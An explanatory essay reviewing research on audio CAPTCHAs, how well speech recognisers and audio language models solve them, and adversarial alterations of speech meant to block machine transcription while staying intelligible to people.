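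Blind people have few ways to pass a CAPTCHA other than the audio version. Abdullah, Karleka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attacks as Defenses* that a site without one must either exclude blind users or leave a way in for bots. But audio CAPTCHAs are especially awkward for blind users, because the screen reader that speaks the page aloud can talk over the recording, and users have to remember the digits while they find the answer box by ear. In earlier work that Abdullah and colleagues cite, people passed less than half the time, while one program passed 91% of the time.

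Programs could solve audio CAPTCHAs well before the current recognisers appeared. *AdvCAPTCHA* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) lists success rates of 45% on an early Google version, 75% on eBay's and 85% on Google's later reCAPTCHA. The attack on reCAPTCHA used ordinary commercial recognisers.

A bot doesn't need rates like these, because it loses little when an attempt fails. If it passes with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100 at a 1% pass rate. Security researchers usually count a CAPTCHA as broken at that rate.

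### Seven schemes and five models

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio CAPTCHA schemes, with 30 puzzles from each, in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*. They describe all seven as widely deployed, though two, Math and Character, come from a 2020 research study. Three small audio language models received the sound directly. Two OpenAI speech recognisers transcribed it, and GPT-4o worked out the answer from the transcript. The researchers also recruited 63 people, 36 of whom had visual impairments.

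The audio language models passed 41.67% of the time on average and the recognisers 49.99%. People passed 61.90% of the time on their first attempt. The table gives the best result for each type of solver.

| Scheme | Task | Best audio language model | Best recogniser | People, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Type numbers, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | Type distorted speech in noise | 97% | 83% | 23% |
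| MTCaptcha | Type numbers over music | 47% | 17% | 80% |
| Telephone | Type noisy, phone-quality speech | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Math | Solve a spoken sum | 63% | 23% | 80% |
| Character | Count how often a digit occurs | 87% | 97% | 50% |
| Arkose Labs | Identify and classify sounds | 47% | 30% | 77% |

The averages understate how well both machines and people do. An attacker would pick the best solver for each scheme, and those solvers pass 69% of the time on average. The human figure of 61.90% is low because three people tried each puzzle and Ding and colleagues recorded only the slowest, so it is the share of puzzles that all three people solved. The success rate for one person must lie between 62% and 87%, and would be about 83% if the three succeeded or failed independently.

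People may therefore still have been better than the machines overall, but that isn't enough for a CAPTCHA. A recogniser solved even the most resistant scheme 30% of the time. Google's noise seems to have been counterproductive, since it stopped far more people than programs. The models Noever and McKee tested had much more trouble with the pair's own puzzle recordings, but GPT-4o still solved 6.9% of them, well above the 1% standard.

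### Puzzles made from attacks

Abdullah and colleagues argue that designers were wrong to add noise, because it makes speech harder to understand for people as well as machines. They looked instead for changes that affect machines more than people, and compared 20 published attacks on speech recognisers.

Most attacks were unsuitable for telling bots from people. A website's operators don't know which recogniser a bot will use, so the change has to work on all of them. Changes calculated from one model's weights often made other recognisers produce a near miss, such as "Juan too tree" for "one two three", which a bot can easily convert back to digits. Removing the faintest parts of the sound, the method that once turned "no evil" into "Kenansville", worked better across recognisers. But a bot could largely undo it by adding a little white noise, which refills the emptied frequencies.

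Their own design, Yeehaw Junction, has three steps:

1. Split the speech into frequency components and delete those below a threshold.
2. Cut the strongest components down to a fixed ceiling.
3. Add white noise and check that a recogniser returns an empty transcript.

The program searches for the mildest clipping that still produces an empty transcript. People can often follow the result because they identify vowels largely by the frequencies of their peaks. In the vowel of "hat", the first two peaks average about 585 and 1,710 Hz. Clipping flattens the peaks without moving them, but it leaves a pattern that is absent from natural speech and from the recognisers' training data.

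Words altered to defeat Microsoft's recogniser also produced empty transcripts from three other commercial services, between 81% and 97% of the time. In the worst case, then, a bot gets some text for 19% of the words. For a puzzle of six words, Abdullah and colleagues multiply:

P(transcription) = (1 − 0.81)⁶ ≈ 0.00005

They give this as 4 in 100,000, though it is nearer 5. The figure is an estimate, as no bot attempted close to 100,000 puzzles. It assumes that a bot's chance of getting a word right doesn't depend on whether it got the others right, which may be wrong if some voices are clearer than others. If a recogniser gets 80% of the words in one puzzle out of five and 4% in the rest, it still gets 19% of all words. But it passes 5% of the puzzles, which is a thousand times the estimate.

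Attackers can also do better by training a network on the altered speech. When Abdullah and colleagues trained small networks this way, the best one recognised 51% of the words. By the same multiplication, it would pass 1.8% of puzzles, above the 1% limit they adopt. They suggest varying the strength of the alteration, which would lower the rate to about 0.5%.

In the listening test, 201 people got an average of 1.21 words wrong in phrases of three or four words, compared with 1.50 for Google's reCAPTCHA. A site that required every word to be right would still reject many people.

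Lee and colleagues tried three related ideas on six-digit puzzles. Kenan removes faint components. Devil adds quiet background noise calculated to mislead recognisers. Volcano mixes digits altered so that only people recognise them with digits played so quietly that, ideally, only machines pick them up. The attack rates in the table are estimated from error rates on single digits. The commercial services date from May 2021, and the attacker combines answers from five of them.

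| Design | Digits required | Commercial recognisers | Recogniser trained on the design | 121 sighted people | 11 blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 6 of 6 | 70.10% | 0.11% | 90% | 92% |
| Kenan | 5 of 6 | 31.91% | 5.10% | 90% | 97% |
| Devil | 6 of 6 | 61.19% | under 0.01% | 79% | 81% |
| Volcano | 3 of 6 | 0.22% | 5.60% | 90% | 97% |

Volcano's 0.22% is the most impressive number here, but it isn't the best an attacker can do. The site accepts three correct digits out of six, so a bot that ignores the recording and types random digits passes 1.6% of the time:

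P(at least 3 of 6) = Σ C(6, t) · 0.1ᵗ · 0.9⁶⁻ᵗ, summed from t = 3 to 6

That is seven times the rate of the combined commercial recognisers, which do worse than they would without listening because the quiet digits lead them to wrong answers. The trained recogniser does even better.

Volcano can at least expose some bots. The combined recognisers typed four or more of the machine-only digits in about 99% of attempts. People did the same in 5% of attempts, so it would also flag some real users as bots. Volcano was the least popular design with both groups, and blind participants needed an average of 33 seconds for it, compared with 20 for ordinary noise.

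### Speech reduced to a few tones

The mouth and throat strengthen certain frequencies in the voice, and the resulting peaks, called formants, shift as the tongue and lips move. Sine-wave speech keeps little except these shifts. Software tracks the first few formants and replaces each with a pure tone that follows its frequency fₖ and strength aₖ:

x̃(t) = Σ aₖ(t) sin(2π ∫ fₖ(τ) dτ), summed over the formants k

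This removes the buzz of the vocal folds and most of the fine detail in consonants. The result sounds like several whistles sliding up and down together. Many listeners don't notice that it is speech until they learn what the words are. After that, the words can seem obvious.

Ding and colleagues built a CAPTCHA called IllusionAudio based on this effect. A speech synthesiser makes clips of up to two seconds, and a program converts them to sine-wave speech. The program then lowers the sampling rate by a random factor to make the conversion hard to reverse. The user hears a normal clip and picks from a small set the sine-wave clip with the same words. None of the five models solved any of the 30 puzzles, whichever prompt the researchers used. All the listeners solved theirs at the first attempt.

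A score of 0% is suspicious for a multiple-choice task, because guessing should sometimes work. Ding and colleagues don't state the number of options. With four, a bot choosing at random would fail all 30 puzzles only 0.75³⁰ = 0.02% of the time, and even with ten it would do so only 4% of the time. Ten combinations of model and prompt failed every puzzle, so the models can't have been guessing at random. They may have given answers in an unusable form, or something in the puzzles may have drawn them to the wrong clip. With four options, a bot choosing at random would pass 25% of the puzzles, more than any of the models did.

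The sample is also small. If a model's true pass rate is p, it fails n puzzles in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 30 puzzles this is about 10%, ten times the usual limit. Pooling all 300 attempts would lower it to 1%, but they don't count as 300 separate trials because they used the same 30 puzzles and closely related models.

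The human score depends on hearing the normal clip. When Ding and colleagues left it out, at least one listener needed more than three attempts on 29 of the 30 puzzles. People could match the whistles to words they already knew, but they couldn't readily understand the whistles alone. The puzzle therefore tests the ability to match two recordings, and a bot receives both of them.

When the sampling rate was left unchanged, a simple program solved all 30 puzzles by comparing loudness, without recognising any words. Changing the sampling rate cut its score to zero. An obvious next attack would be to convert the normal clip to sine-wave speech and look for the most similar option, but the researchers didn't try this.

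They also excluded models trained on sine-wave speech, and acknowledge that such models might succeed. An attacker could easily make the training data, because software can convert any existing collection of transcribed speech into sine-wave speech. Varied training data made recognisers much more robust to noise, so training on sine-wave speech would probably help here too. The perfect score shows that a few models without this training failed a small test, which is weak evidence that the puzzle would keep out a determined attacker.

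### A retest, and puzzles with the wrong answer

Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger comparison in *When Being Wrong Is Right*. They re-created nine earlier schemes, including Yeehaw Junction and Volcano, but left out IllusionAudio because its code isn't public. They tested seven audio language models, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, on 100 puzzles from each scheme. The attacks ranged from only playing the audio to explaining the design, giving a solved example and taking a vote among several answers.

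The strongest attack on each scheme passed between 45% and 100% of the time. Even 45% is about 10,000 times the 2023 estimate for Yeehaw Junction. The re-created puzzles may be easier than the originals, and Bao and colleagues had their own design to promote, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

People did badly on the same two schemes. Of 50 native English speakers, 24% passed Yeehaw Junction and 6% passed Volcano. Lee and colleagues reported a 90% pass rate for Volcano, but they required only three correct digits. When they counted only perfect answers, 25% of their participants passed, so a stricter rule could account for much of the difference.

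Bao and colleagues then design CAPTCHAs around sounds that most people misjudge in the same way, and the site accepts the typical human mistake rather than the correct answer. In one puzzle, the user labels four sounds as rising, falling, steady or noise. Some consist of tones that fade out at one end of the range while new ones fade in at the other, so the sound seems to rise forever. In the other puzzle, the user counts ten sounds. Some of these are too low or too quiet for people to hear, and others contain a gap of a few milliseconds that people don't notice.

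| Puzzle | People | Best machine result | Best guess without listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label four sounds | 78% | 19% | 1.2% |
| Count the sounds | 90% | 17% | 14% |
| Both | 76% | 3% | 0.2% |

The last column follows from how the program makes the puzzles. The correct count is always a whole number from 2 to 8, so a guess is right one time in seven. The models' counts were right barely more often than that. For the labels, "steady" and "noise" are each correct a third of the time, so the best fixed answer is right with probability (1/3)⁴.

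The double puzzle is the strongest design in the comparison, although its 3% success rate for bots is still above the usual limit. If a site allowed three independent attempts, 99% of people and 9% of bots would get through. People took a median of 82 seconds per attempt.

The counting task probably would not survive an attack designed for it. The tests used only general audio language models without extra training. The rules for counting are public and simple, so a short program that ignored very low-pitched or quiet sounds and treated sounds separated by tiny gaps as one would probably count much as people do.

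Bao and colleagues suggest that better machines may do worse on such puzzles because they will measure the sound correctly, but their results give this idea little support. In the labelling puzzles that the models failed, they gave the physically correct label for 0% to 44% of the sounds, depending on the model and prompt. Random labels would be right 25% of the time. Most of the failures look like errors in measuring the sound.

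Accepting the typical mistake as the right answer also penalises people who hear unusually well or badly, as Bao and colleagues concede. This matters particularly for blind users, because Aldholmi's blind listeners understood far more speech in noise than his sighted students did. The volunteers who tried the new puzzles came from a general online panel.

### Hiding words from software

To keep a phone call private, the speaker's device can alter the speech before sending it. The aim is for the other person to understand the speech while software that intercepts the call fails to transcribe it.

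In an early attempt, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2018, *HASP*) designed an Android program that adds noise to the microphone signal before any app receives it. They calculated the noise from a standard summary of the sound, closely related to log-mel features, that most recognisers used as input at the time. This made the noise faster to compute and less dependent on any one recogniser. The noise raised the WER to 84.55% for DeepSpeech and to between 51% and 77% for other systems, including Google's and Microsoft's.

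Even then, the protection was partial. At a WER of 51%, the software still got at least 49% of the words right, which is often enough to work out what a conversation is about. The recognisers in the test are also long out of date.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, aim at live calls and at recognisers the speaker knows nothing about. They argue that noise strong enough to work on any sentence tends to make speech harsh and hard to follow. Their program, AudioShield, works on a compressed description of the speech instead. An encoder E turns the sound x into a set of numbers, the program adds a fixed pattern δ, and a decoder D turns the result back into sound:

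x′ = D(E(x) + δ)

The researchers calculate δ in advance on a recogniser they control, so a call needs only one pass through the encoder and decoder. They also shape δ to resemble the description of another sentence, which makes it more likely to cause errors in unfamiliar recognisers.

AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time on each of seven recognisers, including commercial services from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba. Its success rate averaged 87.5% in a real-time test and 69% when a loudspeaker played the altered speech through the air. Jin and colleagues also report better sound quality than earlier methods, both in listening tests and by automatic measures.

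These rates could make mass surveillance less productive, but they are poor protection for a single secret. If the software fails on 75% of sentences, it would still transcribe about five in a conversation of 20. If the failures are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Some uses of speech don't require anyone to understand the words. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech* (2026) proposes to block transcription and hide the speaker's identity while keeping the rhythm and melody that software uses to screen for dementia. A designer can therefore, in principle, distort the words much more than in a phone call, where the listener has to understand them.

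### Recordings that outlast the protection

A website can replace a broken CAPTCHA the next day, but a speaker can't change a recording that someone else has stored. Whoever has it can try each new recogniser on it, and only one has to work. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If, for illustration, there were a 20% chance each year of a recogniser that could transcribe the recording, the protection would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰).

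CAPTCHAs provide the closest evidence on how long such protection lasts. The Yeehaw Junction and Volcano CAPTCHAs resisted the recognisers of their time, but within two or three years audio language models passed re-created versions at least 45% of the time. Those versions were new puzzles rather than the old recordings, and digits or short phrases are easier to guess than conversation. Even so, the results give no reason to think that altered speech stays unrecognisable to machines for long.

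Programs for cleaning the sound have had less success so far. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) examined noise that hides who is speaking. Cleaning methods that used no knowledge of how the noise was made left the speaker less well hidden, but two lowered the WER only slightly and the others raised it. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) also found that most cleaning methods weakened the protective noise but distorted the speech, which made the cleaned recordings less useful to the attacker.

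Instead of cleaning the recording, an eavesdropper could train a recogniser on protected speech, which may work better. Anyone with the protection software can make unlimited training data by running it on speech that already has transcripts. Jin and colleagues have published AudioShield's code. They report that AudioShield resisted the countermeasures they tried, but they could not test recognisers that didn't exist yet.

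Better design also can't keep altered speech private from human listeners. If a friend can understand it, the words are still in the sound, and an eavesdropper who cares enough about one conversation can pay someone to transcribe it. Altering the speech only makes it harder to search thousands of conversations automatically.

End-to-end encryption protects a private call better than altered speech does, because an interceptor gets no usable sound. Encryption doesn't help when the untrusted software is at the receiving end, as with a meeting service that has to play the speech but might also transcribe it. Altered speech could help in that case, but only if a transcript made a few years later would not harm the speaker.
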